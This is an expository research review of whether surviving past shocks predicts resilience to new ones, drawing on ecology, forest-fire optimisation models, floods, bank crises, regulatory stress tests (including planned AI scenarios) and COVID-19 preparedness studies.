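Ecologists have studied this question as co-tolerance, the relation between a species' tolerance of one stress and its tolerance of another. In Vinebrooke and colleagues' 2004 model, a stress removes every species sensitive to it, so a further stress matters only if it affects species that survived the first. *Managing for Interactions between Local and Global Stressors of Ecosystems* gives the example of a coral reef. Warming bleaches the coral, and the fish that depend on it die out locally. Fishing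 then reduces the number of species further only if some of the remaining species are sensitive to it.

Suppose a reef has 100 fish species, and warming or fishing alone would each remove 40 of them. If the same 40 are sensitive to both, co-tolerance is positive, and fishing removes none of the 60 species that survived the warming. If the two sensitivities are unrelated, fishing removes 40% of the survivors and leaves 36. If all 40 species sensitive to fishing survived the warming, co-tolerance is negative and 20 remain.

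A species picked at random from the original reef has a 60% chance of withstanding fishing. If it has survived the warming, that chance becomes 100%, 60% or 33%, depending on how tolerance of warming and tolerance of fishing are related. In the 33% case the likelihood ratio is one third, so past survival is evidence against future survival. Resilience to one kind of shock can therefore be negatively related to resilience to another, not just weakly related. For example, a hospital that got through years of tight budgets by closing its spare wards is worse prepared for an epidemic as a result.

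*Combined and Interactive Effects of Global Climate Change and Toxicants on Populations* describes experiments with insects and other small invertebrates from a stream polluted with metals. These communities had become tolerant of metals because the most sensitive species had disappeared. When researchers exposed them to unfamiliar stresses, they suffered more than communities from a clean stream. One likely reason is that a community with fewer species is less likely to include some that tolerate the new stress.

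Negative co-tolerance is not a general rule. *Sensitivities to global change drivers may correlate positively or negatively*, a study of families of the seaweed *Fucus vesiculosus*, reports that both positive and negative correlations can occur within one species. *Effects of multiple stressors on river biofilms depend on the time scale* tested combinations of warming, hydrological stress and pesticides on the films of microbes that coat riverbeds. In 71% of combinations, the joint effect did not differ significantly from the sum of the separate effects. In most of the others it was smaller, as one would expect if the same organisms were sensitive to both stresses.

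Whether "additive" means that the stresses are unrelated depends on what one measures. *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors* sets out the standard calculation for additive effects, which for the reef gives 60 + 60 − 100 = 20 species. That is the outcome under negative co-tolerance, while unrelated sensitivities would leave 36. The biofilm result therefore does not show how often tolerance of one stress carries over to another, though it suggests that surviving one stress seldom guarantees surviving the next.

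### Systems tuned to familiar threats

Engineers can create a similar problem when they concentrate protection on the threats they expect. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, illustrate this with a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every other tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. To maximise the average number of trees left after a fire, the forester has to leave some squares empty as firebreaks.

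Random planting works badly at high densities because most of the trees form one connected mass that a single spark can destroy. A planned forest can be much denser. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, each where it would raise the expected yield most, and more than 90% of the squares still held trees after an average fire.

The best plan depends on where sparks tend to land, which the forester might learn from past fires. The plan places firebreaks close together where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken stands of trees where sparks are rare. As long as sparks follow the old pattern, most fires are small and the forest has an excellent record. If sparks instead start landing evenly across the forest, large fires become more likely than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through. Carlson and Doyle use the term "highly optimized tolerance"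 for this combination of robustness to expected disturbances and extreme sensitivity to unexpected disturbances and design flaws.

Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, describe a simpler relative of the forest model that has no map, only kinds of event, their probabilities and a limited stock of protection. A small example shows how it works. Two threats make up 90% and 10% of all shocks. The average loss from each is its frequency divided by the units of protection against it, and there are four units to share out. The best split is three units against the common threat and one against the rare one, which gives an average loss of

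0.9 ÷ 3 + 0.1 ÷ 1 = 0.4.

An even split loses 0.9 ÷ 2 + 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Now suppose that the frequencies swap.

| Protection | Average loss at the old frequencies | Average loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Three units and one unit | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Two units each | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Anyone who compared the two systems' records would choose the tuned one, but after the swap it would lose almost twice as much as the other. A smaller change could also matter, because the tuned system does better only while the formerly common threat makes up more than 75% of shocks. An even split helps when the mix of known threats changes, but it gives no protection against a threat that nobody had thought of when dividing the four units.

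Competition can push systems towards this kind of fragility without any designer. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, simulated a population of up to 1,000 small forests that reproduced with random mutations, while the worst performers died. They scored one type, the "hares", on the damage from a single spark in each generation, and the other, the "tortoises", on average performance against all possible sparks. The hares lost their firebreaks in the corner where sparks were rare, because trees there raised their scores in most generations. During quiet periods the hares took all but the 50 places that the simulation reserved for tortoises. When a spark landed in the unprotected corner, the hares collapsed to their own 50 reserved places. The tortoises multiplied for a while, and then the hares took over again.

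In this model, selection during a long calm leaves the population more vulnerable, whereas selection among the firms in the previous section removed the weak and left a safer group. By the time the rare spark arrives, about 95% of the forests are vulnerable to it, and they all fail together. Zhou and colleagues say the model could also describe competing companies or technologies. For example, a company that keeps paper records and staff who can work without computers has higher costs every year until it needs them.

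Learning can have the same effect. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* (Stromberg and Carlson, 2006) models an ageing immune system in which the body can hold only a fixed number of immune cells. After each infection, the body keeps memory cells that recognise that infection, and these replace unspecialised cells that could respond to new ones. With these memory cells, a second bout of the same infection did about a sixth of the damage of the first in one simulation. Over a series of 400 infections, the expected damage from the next one fell until about the 250th. It then rose, because so few unspecialised cells remained that a rare infection could be catastrophic. Judged on its record up to the 250th infection, the system would have seemed to be getting steadily safer.

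The timing depends on numbers that Stromberg and Carlson chose, and their model leaves out much of real immunity, but it shows how repeated shocks can build resilience at first and reduce it later. The crucial assumption is that preparing for familiar shocks uses up resources that unfamiliar ones would require. This holds for an emergency agency with a fixed budget if it hires more flood specialists after every flood. The assumption fails if each flood brings the agency a larger budget, or skills such as logistics that are useful in any emergency.

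### Objections to the forest model

Carlson and Doyle caution that their grid does not realistically represent any particular system, including real forests. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) raise a more specific objection in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*. The forester in the original model cares only about the average harvest and is indifferent to the risk of losing nearly everything. A forester who dislikes large losses would also divide up the big stands in the quiet areas, which reduces the average harvest only slightly. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, moderate risk aversion lowered the average yield from 0.904 to 0.900, and strong risk aversion lowered it to 0.888. Fires that destroy the whole forest disappeared. Newman and colleagues expected such a forest to cope better with changed spark patterns and faulty firebreaks, but they did not test this.

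The example with four units of protection behaves as expected. Moving half a unit from the common threat to the rare one raises the ordinary loss only from 0.40 to 0.43, but cuts the loss after the swap from 0.93 to 0.64. This kind of fragility thus results from what designers choose to maximise. An institution's budget and targets may reveal more about its fragility than its record does. If managers answer only for average cost or average waiting times, they have little reason to shift protection to the rare threat.

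Much of the other criticism concerns power laws. Carlson and Doyle offered their model partly to explain why the sizes of fires, power cuts and similar events follow power laws. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that they had to assume three other power laws to get this one. Newman and colleagues calculated that in the model the share of fires above a given size should fall with an exponent of 3/2, whereas the exponent for real forest fires is about 1/2. Manning and colleagues answer that the exponent is 3/2 when firebreaks are plentiful. When firebreaks are scarce, a related version of the model gives 1/2, which agrees well with wildfire data.

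This dispute has little bearing on how strong a record of past resilience is as evidence. A model could predict the sizes of fires perfectly and still be wrong about how forests respond when the pattern of sparks changes. The claim that tuned systems cope badly with change needs evidence from real systems that faced a familiar shock and then an unfamiliar one.

### Floods and droughts

Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022), in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, assembled 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. The events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. Experts scored the change in damage between the two events from −2 (a large decrease) to +2 (a large increase). They used the same scale to score changes in three things that affect damage: the severity of the event (hazard), the people and property in its path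 (exposure), and how easily they came to harm (vulnerability).

People seem to learn from these disasters. Vulnerability fell in 80% of the pairs, including all eight in which the later event was about as severe as the earlier one but did less damage. But of the seven later events that were much more severe than the earlier ones, probably beyond anything local people had experienced, six did more damage and none did less.

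One of the seven was in Malmö, Sweden. The city's sewers had coped fairly well with a rainstorm of a severity expected about once in 24 years, which did €6 million of damage. In 2014, a storm of a severity expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the sewers, flooded basements across the denser parts of the city and cost about €66 million. Cape Town had added a dam to its water supply and worked out ways to limit demand after the two-year drought of 2003–2004. The drought that began in 2015 lasted four years and reduced the city's reserves to almost nothing.

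Kreibich and colleagues point out that large structures have design limits. A levee, for example, holds back water only up to a certain height. While it works, it may also encourage people to build on the land behind it, just as a reservoir encourages farmers to use more water. Years of successful protection can therefore increase the damage from a rare event. Similarly, good firebreaks elsewhere in a forest make it worthwhile to plant densely where fires rarely start.

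The study did not test highly optimized tolerance, and its findings fit the theory only loosely, since more severe floods would do more damage even to a town whose defences were not tuned to any particular threat. In the seven pairs, however, better management after the earlier event almost never made up for the greater severity of the later one. The scores rest on expert judgement, and there are only seven pairs. The later events were also larger than the earlier ones but not different in kind, so the people in charge at least knew what sort of defence they needed.

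In two pairs of floods, the later one did less damage although the experts rated it somewhat more severe. Barcelona's losses fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018, after the city spent about €136 million on drainage works. The 2018 storm brought more rain, 45 millimetres against 38, but it fell over 21 hours instead of four, which may have put less strain on the sewers. The Danube in Germany and Austria is a more convincing case. Its peak flow at one gauge was 31% higher in 2013 than in 2002, yet damage fell from €4 billion to €2.3 billion. Between the two floods, the countries spent around €3.6 billion on flood protection, tightened building codes and reorganised their warning services. They had eleven years to do this, far longer than a bank or hospital could expect if AI tools made attacks on it more severe every few months.

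## Banks in the crises of 1998 and 2007–2008

Banks also had nine years to learn between the financial crisis of 1998 and the one that began in 2007, and hundreds of American banks went through both. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) uses those banks to test whether a bank's losses in one crisis predict its losses in the next.

The 1998 crisis began on 17 August, when Russia defaulted on its government debt. Hedge funds and banks' trading desks had bought large amounts of this debt because they believed the International Monetary Fund and Western governments would never let Russia default. Investors who had borrowed to make these bets then had to sell other securities to raise cash, which pushed down prices in markets that had little to do with Russia. By mid-October the US stock market had lost about 20% of its value. Citigroup and Chase Manhattan lost about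 half of their market value in the two months after the default.

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund in Connecticut, had almost never had a losing month before the spring of 1998. It began that year with about $5 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, and lost 44% of its capital in August alone. Its bankruptcy would have been costly for the large banks that had lent to it or traded with it, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for a group of them to put in about $3.6 billion. Robert Rubin, then US Treasury Secretary, called the crisis the worst in fifty years.

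### Learning or persistence

Under the learning hypothesis of Fahlenbrach and colleagues, a bank that suffers badly in a crisis may become more cautious and do better in the next one. This predicts a negative correlation between banks' returns in the two crises. Their business model hypothesis is that a bank's weakness comes from how it does business, which it doesn't change because changing would be unprofitable or difficult. This predicts a positive correlation. The null hypothesis is that every crisis is unique, so a bank's losses in one don't help predict its losses in the next. Sanders (2013), summarizing the published version in *This Time Is the Same*, points out that learning could also remove the differences between banks, which would look much like the null hypothesis.

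Bankers tended to say they had learned from the 1998 crisis. The chief executive of Lehman Brothers, who had held the job in 1998, said in March 2008 that "We learned a ton in '98". Lehman went bankrupt six months later. An executive at Credit Suisse, which did relatively well in 2007–2008, told one of the researchers that the bank had learned a lot from its difficulties in 1998. Credit Suisse was nevertheless among the banks that collapsed in 2023 (Damodaran 2023, *Breach of Trust*).

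Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied 347 listed US banks that existed in both July 1998 and late 2006. For 1998, they measured how far each bank's shares fell from 3 August to their lowest point before the end of the year. The average fall was 26%. For the later crisis, they used each bank's annualized share return from July 2007 to December 2008, which averaged −31%.

For each percentage point of equity value that a bank lost in 1998, it lost on average an extra 0.66 points a year in 2007–2008. A bank whose shares fell by 40% in 1998 would therefore, on average, have done about 13 points a year worse in the later crisis than one whose shares fell by 20%. After adjusting for size, leverage (the ratio of a bank's assets to its equity) and other characteristics, the link was about three-quarters as strong and roughly as important as leverage.

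Share prices measure owners' losses rather than whether a bank kept operating, so the researchers also counted failures, including closures by regulators, bankruptcies, forced removals from a stock exchange and takeovers below the market price. By the end of 2009, 26 of the banks (7.5%) had failed. Banks whose 1998 returns were one standard deviation (12.5 percentage points) lower were five percentage points more likely to fail. That is a large increase relative to the average, but about seven in eight such banks would still have survived.

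Most of the effect came from the banks that had done worst in 1998. The fifth of banks with the largest losses that year did almost 23 points a year worse in 2007–2008 than the fifth with the smallest, while the groups in between did not differ significantly from the best. The link held only among banks with assets above the median of about $2 billion. Smaller banks had lost just as much in 1998, but their losses did not predict how they would do later. A method less sensitive to extreme cases gave a similarly important effect for the full sample, but it was significant only at the 12% level.

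### Why the same banks suffered again

Losses in 1998 predicted losses in 2007–2008 about equally well whether or not a bank had changed its chief executive, and about 43% had the same one in 1998 and 2006. This suggests that the repeated losses were not simply due to the same reckless people staying in charge. Banks whose shares had rebounded strongly after the 1998 crisis also did no worse in 2007–2008, once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. This is evidence against the idea that banks remembered the recovery better than the crash because anyone who bought risky bonds at the bottom in 1998 made large profits.

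Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at the 51 banks that were in the worst-performing third in both crises. Before each crisis, these banks had about 30% more leverage than the others. They had also grown faster over the previous three years, by 45% before 1998 and by 70% before 2007. In 2006 they got 18% of their funding from debt due within a year, compared with 8.5% at other banks. Lenders can refuse to renew such debt in a panic, which forces a bank to sell assets when prices are low. These traits explain only part of the link between banks' performance in the two crises. Adjusting for growth weakened the link by a quarter, and adjusting for short-term funding left it unchanged.

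Banks hit hard in 1998 went on to have more leverage in 2006, so they had not made their funding safer. The study cannot rule out that they learned something in other ways, for instance by choosing assets that looked safe but turned out not to be.

Countries along the Danube spent billions on flood protection after 2002, but these banks changed little. One possible reason is that leverage raises a bank's profits as long as nothing goes wrong, whereas a town gains nothing in dry years from being exposed to floods. Fahlenbrach and colleagues note that their results are consistent with banks doing what was best for their shareholders, who may have expected to gain more in good years than they would lose in a crisis. Whether an institution learns from a shock may therefore depend on whether the people who run it benefit from staying exposed.

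### Losses are more informative than survival

All 347 banks survived 1998, so survival (a likelihood ratio of one) cannot help predict which of them would fail ten years later, but how much each bank lost in 1998 did help. We can roughly estimate how much it helped from the figure of 51 banks, if each third contained about 116 banks.

| | Worst third in 2007–2008 | Other banks in 2007–2008 | Share in the worst third |
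|---|---|---|---|
| Worst third in 1998 | 51 | 65 | 44% |
| Other banks in 1998 | 65 | 166 | 28% |

Banks that performed in the worst third in 1998 had a 44% chance of doing so again in 2007–2008, compared with 28% for other banks and 33% for all banks. A bank's record in 1998 therefore helps predict how it did in the later crisis, but more than half of the banks that did worst in 1998 avoided the worst third in 2007–2008.

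The sample excludes banks founded after 1998, so it can't show whether surviving the 1998 crisis made a bank safer than one with no record. It also excludes banks that disappeared before 2006, perhaps including some that the 1998 crisis had weakened. The study only compares banks with one another, so it couldn't detect whether they had all become a little safer after 1998.

The two crises were also alike. In both, investors lost heavily on assets they had considered safe, sold other assets to raise cash and stopped lending to anyone who looked weak. Banks that depended on short-term debt were vulnerable both times, so a bank's losses in 1998 should have been a good predictor of its losses in 2007–2008. By contrast, returns over a similar stretch of 1997, when there was no crisis in the US, did not predict losses in 2007–2008, and losses in 1998 did not predict returns in the calm years 2005–2006.

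### Later tests of persistence

Du, Karolyi and Li (2024), in *Back to Basics*, repeated the test with US banking crises that began in 1984, 1990 and 2007. They measured each bank's average return on the worst days for bank shares during a crisis. Performance in one crisis again predicted performance in the next, but not once they accounted for measures based on recent share prices, including beta and the bank's size. Beta, the main one, measures how strongly a bank's shares move with the stock market as a whole.

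Fahlenbrach and colleagues had also adjusted for beta, and found that a bank's record still had predictive power. The two studies measured beta and crisis losses over different periods, which may explain the disagreement. If Du and colleagues are right, a bank's record is a proxy for a lasting taste for risk that investors can already see. The record would then matter most for institutions that have no share price, such as courts and hospitals.

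The evidence for 2020 is less direct. Financial shares fell 29% in the first months of the pandemic, 20 points more than the S&P 500, according to Financial Planning's *Financial stocks’ $1T wipeout brings echoes of 2008* (2020). Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2025), in *Systemic Risk Measures*, studied stress episodes from 1907 to 2023, including the pandemic, and found that across these episodes, measures of how a firm's shares move with the market in bad times helped predict which firms would suffer most. But these measures come from share prices just before each episode, so they do not show whether the banks that did worst in 2008 also did worst in 2020.

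The bank failures of 2023, which began with Silicon Valley Bank, are a better test because they had a different cause. In 2007–2008 borrowers could not repay their mortgages, whereas in 2023 the trouble came from rising interest rates. Meiselman, Nagel and Purnanandam (2023), in *Judging Banks’ Risk by the Profits They Report*, found that banks with a high return on equity before a crisis had worse returns on the crisis's worst days. This was true in the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, in 2007–2010 and in 2023, and they had already drafted the paper when the 2023 failures happened. High profits in good times are partly payment for taking risks that have not yet gone wrong.

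Measures that regulators and researchers adopted in response to a particular crisis did much worse. A high share of non-interest income was a strong warning sign in 2007–2010, but it was unrelated to losses in the savings and loan crisis, and banks with more of it did better in 2023. A bank's general appetite for risk therefore seems to persist across different kinds of financial crisis, though its specific weakness may not.

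Investors had some sense of which banks were risky in 2023, but not of how they would fail. Du and colleagues found that Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, which all failed that spring, had betas in the top 5% in 2022. Yet Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and colleagues (2024), in *Investor Attention to Bank Risk During the Spring 2023 Bank Run*, found that before the run, bank shares mostly did not respond to uninsured deposits or unrealised losses on bonds, the two risks at the centre of it. *Pricing Tail Risks* (2025) reports that investors took account of uninsured deposits and high leverage separately, but missed the danger of a bank having both.

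### Stress tests as a substitute for a record

Supervisors use stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a crisis. They describe a hypothetical shock, such as a recession with a given rise in unemployment and fall in house prices. Models project each bank's losses and income from data on its loans and investments, and the supervisors check how much capital would be left. The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 large banks against a severe global recession with stress in property and corporate debt markets. It projected losses of nearly $708 billion and found that the banks would have enough capital to absorb them and keep lending.

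Such a test uses the bank's current balance sheet rather than its past record, so it doesn't matter if the bank has changed since the last crisis. It also works for banks too young to have been through one. However, somebody has to think of the right shock to test.

Silicon Valley Bank, founded in 1983, had survived the dot-com crash and the crisis of 2007–2008. During the technology boom of 2020 and 2021, its customers, many of them start-ups, deposited far more money than it could lend out. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5% by February 2023. On 9 March 2023, after the bank announced a loss on bonds it had sold, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

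The Federal Reserve's severe stress-test scenario for 2022 was a deep recession in which short-term interest rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell. This resembled the crises supervisors remembered, but that year there was no deep recession and interest rates rose. Silicon Valley Bank had grown so quickly that it was not due for its first test until 2024. If it had taken the 2022 test, the fall in long-term rates would have made its bonds more valuable, so the test would probably not have revealed the bank's main weakness, its exposure to rising rates.

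Meiselman and colleagues argue that supervisors build risk models around past experience, so the models may miss whatever causes the next crisis. Acharya and colleagues add that stress scenarios may not change as risks do. Supervisors can partly correct for this by running several very different scenarios, including some that look unlikely, but a bank's passing result is still evidence only about the shocks in those scenarios.

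### Scenarios that involve AI

In January 2026, a committee of MPs noted that neither the Bank of England nor the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, ran AI-specific stress tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The MPs called for such tests and criticised the regulators for taking a "wait and see" approach. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), rejected that description. She wrote that the Bank was analysing how AI might affect the economy and markets, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and developing simulations with other countries' authorities to find out when AI trading agents might all react in the same way and worsen a panic.

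By November the plans were more definite. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models. The test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services such as payments. The authorities also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 to practise coordinating their own response to several AI-related incidents at once.

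Plans to test AI's effects on markets are less advanced. The Bank of England's current exercise on private markets, which covers investors and asset managers as well as banks, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies. AI is one option for the next such exercise, but in October the Bank had not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

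A crash in AI shares would probably hurt banks through bad loans and forced sales, as in 1998 and 2007, so their losses in those crises are some guide to how they would fare. Those losses are much weaker evidence of whether a bank could restore its payment systems while AI-assisted attackers were also disrupting other banks. The 2027 test should be better evidence of that than any bank's financial history, provided that the attackers in the scenario are about as capable as real ones. Real attackers may soon be more capable than that. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

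## Earlier epidemics and preparedness scores as predictors of COVID-19 outcomes

Before 2020, people could try to predict how a country would cope with a pandemic from its record in earlier epidemics or from scores for such things as its laboratories, hospitals and emergency plans. Supervisors can judge a bank in similar ways, by its losses in past crises or by a test of its current balance sheet. In 2020, COVID-19 reached almost every country within a few months, so researchers could check both epidemic records and preparedness scores against how countries fared.

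By the spring of 2020, several rich countries had higher death rates from COVID-19 than the United States had had at the same stage of the 1918 influenza pandemic, even though health authorities had contained SARS, Ebola and the 2009 influenza pandemic without exceptional numbers of deaths worldwide. Lin and Meissner (2020), in *A Note on Long-Run Persistence of Public Health Outcomes in Pandemics*, remark that this earlier success suggested a high level of preparedness.

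### Deaths in 1918 and deaths in 2020

The 1918 pandemic lasted until 1920 and killed roughly 50 million people, or 2.6% of the world's population. Lin and Meissner asked whether the countries that suffered most in that pandemic also did badly in 2020. For 22 countries, they measured how fast total COVID-19 deaths grew per day, on average, in the 35 days after the first death. They adjusted for region, population density, income and two measures of culture.

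Each additional 100 influenza deaths per 100,000 people in 1918–1920 was associated with daily growth about 1.7 percentage points faster (a coefficient of 0.165 per 1,000 deaths). SARS deaths in 2002–2003 had the opposite relationship. Each SARS death per 100,000 people was associated with daily growth about 16 percentage points slower (a coefficient of −0.161), although only Hong Kong had lost that many people to the disease. The influenza result fits the persistence hypothesis that researchers tested on banks, while the SARS result fits the learning hypothesis.

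The country data stop on 17 April 2020, when Spain and Italy, which had also suffered badly in 1918, were among the countries with the most deaths per head. *Persistent Pandemics* (Lin and Meissner, 2021) extended the analysis to 39 countries and to the first 60 days after the first death. Both links kept their direction and remained statistically significant, but the coefficients shrank to 0.022 for 1918 and −0.077 for SARS. Part of the drop may reflect the longer period, since deaths usually grow fastest at the start.

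The historical figures changed too. India's rose from 610 influenza deaths per 100,000 people in the first version to 5,220 in the second, and Austria's rose from 330 to 970. Among the 15 Western countries listed in the first version, the correlation between influenza mortality and COVID-19 deaths per head was 0.87 in mid-April 2020. It falls to 0.66 with COVID-19 deaths up to October, and to 0.32 with the revised influenza figures as well. Among all 30 countries outside Asia in the second version, it is only 0.05. These correlations don't adjust for other differences between countries, but they suggest that mortality in 1918 predicted where COVID-19 struck hard first better than it predicted which countries had the most deaths per head by the autumn.

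Lin and Meissner also compared 46 American cities, counting days in each epidemic from when deaths passed 0.5 per 100,000. At the same point in each epidemic, 10% more deaths in 1918 were associated with about 3% more from COVID-19 (a coefficient of 0.341, or 0.38 in the later version). However, this calculation removes lasting differences between cities, so it mostly shows that the two death curves had similar shapes. Comparing growth rates between cities is a better way to test whether the same places did badly in both epidemics. Cities where deaths grew ten points a day faster in 1918 saw them grow about three points a day faster in the first four weeks of COVID-19.

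This could mean that some cities had always been badly run, or that the 1918 epidemic did lasting harm. To separate the two, Lin and Meissner used First World War army training camps. Soldiers spread influenza to nearby cities, so mortality grew faster in cities close to heavily infected camps, for reasons that had little to do with how those cities were governed. When the researchers used only this variation, the link with COVID-19 became about twice as strong. Heavy losses may have made people less trusting, and they may have passed this distrust on to their children. The shock itself would then have made the cities more vulnerable. But the estimate is only marginally significant after accounting for similarities between neighbouring cities.

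Foster, Elderd and colleagues (2022), however, found no link in *Estimating R0 from early exponential growth*. They used the first three weeks of deaths in 43 American cities to estimate how many people each infected person went on to infect. Their estimates for 1918 and 2020 had a correlation of 0.114, which could easily be due to chance. They used the same historical source as Lin and Meissner but different starting dates. Lin and Meissner also weighted their growth comparison by population, which gives New York, where COVID-19 spread fastest, a large influence.

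Foster and colleagues suggest that cities may have changed too much in a century for the old pattern to hold. Nashville, for example, grew enormously while St Louis shrank. The 1968 influenza pandemic is a useful check because it came halfway between the 1918 pandemic and COVID-19. In Lin and Meissner's tests, fast epidemic growth in 1918 did not predict fast epidemic growth in 1968 either. A city's experience in 1918 therefore seems to be weak evidence about how it would cope with a respiratory epidemic today.

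### SARS and the speed of the response

SARS was a much smaller but much more recent epidemic, which killed 774 of the 8,096 people known to have caught it. The virus is closely related to the one that causes COVID-19, but too few people caught SARS for immunity to explain why affected countries might have done better in 2020. Any benefit must have come from what people and governments had learned.

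Huang, Teoh and colleagues (2020), in *The potential impact of previous exposure to SARS or MERS*, compared 94 countries. After adjusting for income, testing policy, democracy and other factors, they found that countries that had had cases of SARS or MERS (another coronavirus disease, first identified in 2012) recorded fewer COVID-19 cases in the 30 days following their first case. The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The wide difference they estimated, 225.6 cases per 100,000 people, is hard to believe because even by 11 May 2020, countries without SARS deaths had recorded fewer than 100 cases per 100,000 on average.

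Google searches provide more direct evidence that places with experience of SARS reacted sooner. In *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ru, Yang and Zou (2020) studied searches between 20 and 31 January 2020, when most countries had no confirmed cases. They estimate that people in places with SARS deaths searched for "SARS" about five times more than people elsewhere, and also searched more for "coronavirus".

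Governments in these places also acted when they had fewer cases. Ru and colleagues tracked when 142 governments introduced the strictest form of six measures, such as closing all schools or workplaces. Each doubling of confirmed cases raised the daily chance of closing all schools by about 150% in places that had had SARS deaths, compared with about 50% in those that had not. The pattern was weaker for countries that had had SARS cases but no deaths, which suggests that a frightening outbreak affects later responses more than a mild one.

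Most of the places that SARS hit hardest are in East Asia, so some other feature of the region might explain their success against COVID-19. Ru and colleagues excluded mainland China, adjusted for each country's continent and trade with China, and found the same pattern outside Asia. But only a few places outside Asia had recorded any SARS deaths, including Canada with about 44 and France with one.

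Lin and Meissner's figures show how hard it is to isolate the effect of SARS.

| Place | SARS deaths per 100,000 people | COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people by 1 October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 4.45 | 1.41 |
| Taiwan | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Singapore | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Canada | 0.13 | 25.04 |
| Japan | 0 | 1.25 |
| South Korea | 0 | 0.81 |
| New Zealand | 0 | 0.52 |
| Germany | 0 | 11.39 |
| United States | 0 | 63.15 |

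Hong Kong, which had the most SARS deaths, lost slightly more people per head to COVID-19 than Japan and South Korea, which had none. Ru and colleagues point out that Canada did much better than the United States, but it did worse than Germany. These comparisons suggest that a country's own SARS deaths are a poor measure of what it learned. They don't rule out learning, since South Korea had a deadly MERS outbreak in 2015 and people in Japan could watch SARS spread through nearby countries.

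Lin and Meissner tried to account for culture by adjusting for individualism and a Confucian tradition. The link with SARS held in both versions of their study, but in the later one a Confucian tradition was also associated with much slower growth in deaths. Only seven of the 39 places had any SARS deaths, and four of those seven also count as Confucian, so the two influences are very hard to separate statistically.

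Political differences are another possible explanation. Lin and Meissner cite surveys from 2010–2014 in which about 57% of people in five East Asian societies trusted their civil service, compared with 46% in six Western countries. They think competent and trusted officials made it easier to learn from SARS, and note that East Asian pandemic plans often mention SARS. If they are right, a less trusted government might have learned much less from a similar scare. Regime type is a less convincing explanation. Huang and colleagues found more recorded cases in full democracies than under authoritarian regimes, but flawed democracies did about as well as the authoritarian countries. Some authoritarian countries may also have failed to report cases.

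### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security Index is meant to measure preparedness directly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, publishes it with academic and commercial partners. *Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes the first edition, published in October 2019. That edition scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 based on 140 questions about prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms and wider risks. The average score was 40.2, and fewer than 5% of countries reached the top tier for responding rapidly to an epidemic. The United States and the United Kingdom scored highest.

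The index correctly showed that the world was unprepared, but its ranking of countries was a much poorer guide to COVID-19 outcomes. Baum and colleagues found that by 19 October 2020, countries with higher scores tended to have more COVID-19 deaths per head (a correlation of 0.35). Vietnam and New Zealand had few deaths but ranked only 50th and 35th. Some high scorers, including Australia, Thailand and South Korea, also did well, so the ranking was not simply reversed.

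Baum and colleagues list ten things that the index missed or measured badly, including geography, inequality, sick pay and political leadership. An island can close its borders more easily than a country with a major air hub. The United States scored well for training epidemiologists, but politicians prevented its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from applying that expertise. England paid private companies with no relevant experience to trace contacts by telephone, even though its local governments employed experienced contact tracers.

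There are also two reasons to doubt the correlation itself. High-scoring countries tend to have older populations, which COVID-19 kills at much higher rates, and they are better at counting the dead. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in a study of 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in a normal period, for 2020 and 2021. They then divided each country's total by the number of COVID-19 deaths it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate:

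mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (American death rate × number of people).

The age-adjusted mortality ratio divides a country's excess deaths by the number it would have had at American rates for each age group. A country with 30,000 excess deaths, where American rates would have produced 20,000, has a ratio of 1.5. Before the adjustment for age, the correlation between index scores and excess death rates was +0.11. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries appeared to have done better. After adjusting for income as well, a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a worldwide average ratio of 1.79.

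The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, which was published too late to forecast how countries would handle COVID-19. This seems to have made little difference, because Ledesma and colleagues got nearly identical results with the 2019 edition. The source of the death estimates mattered far more. The effect of five more points on the index was −0.21 in the main analysis, which used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. It was 0.07 with estimates from the World Health Organization and 0.01 with those from *The Economist*, neither distinguishable from zero.

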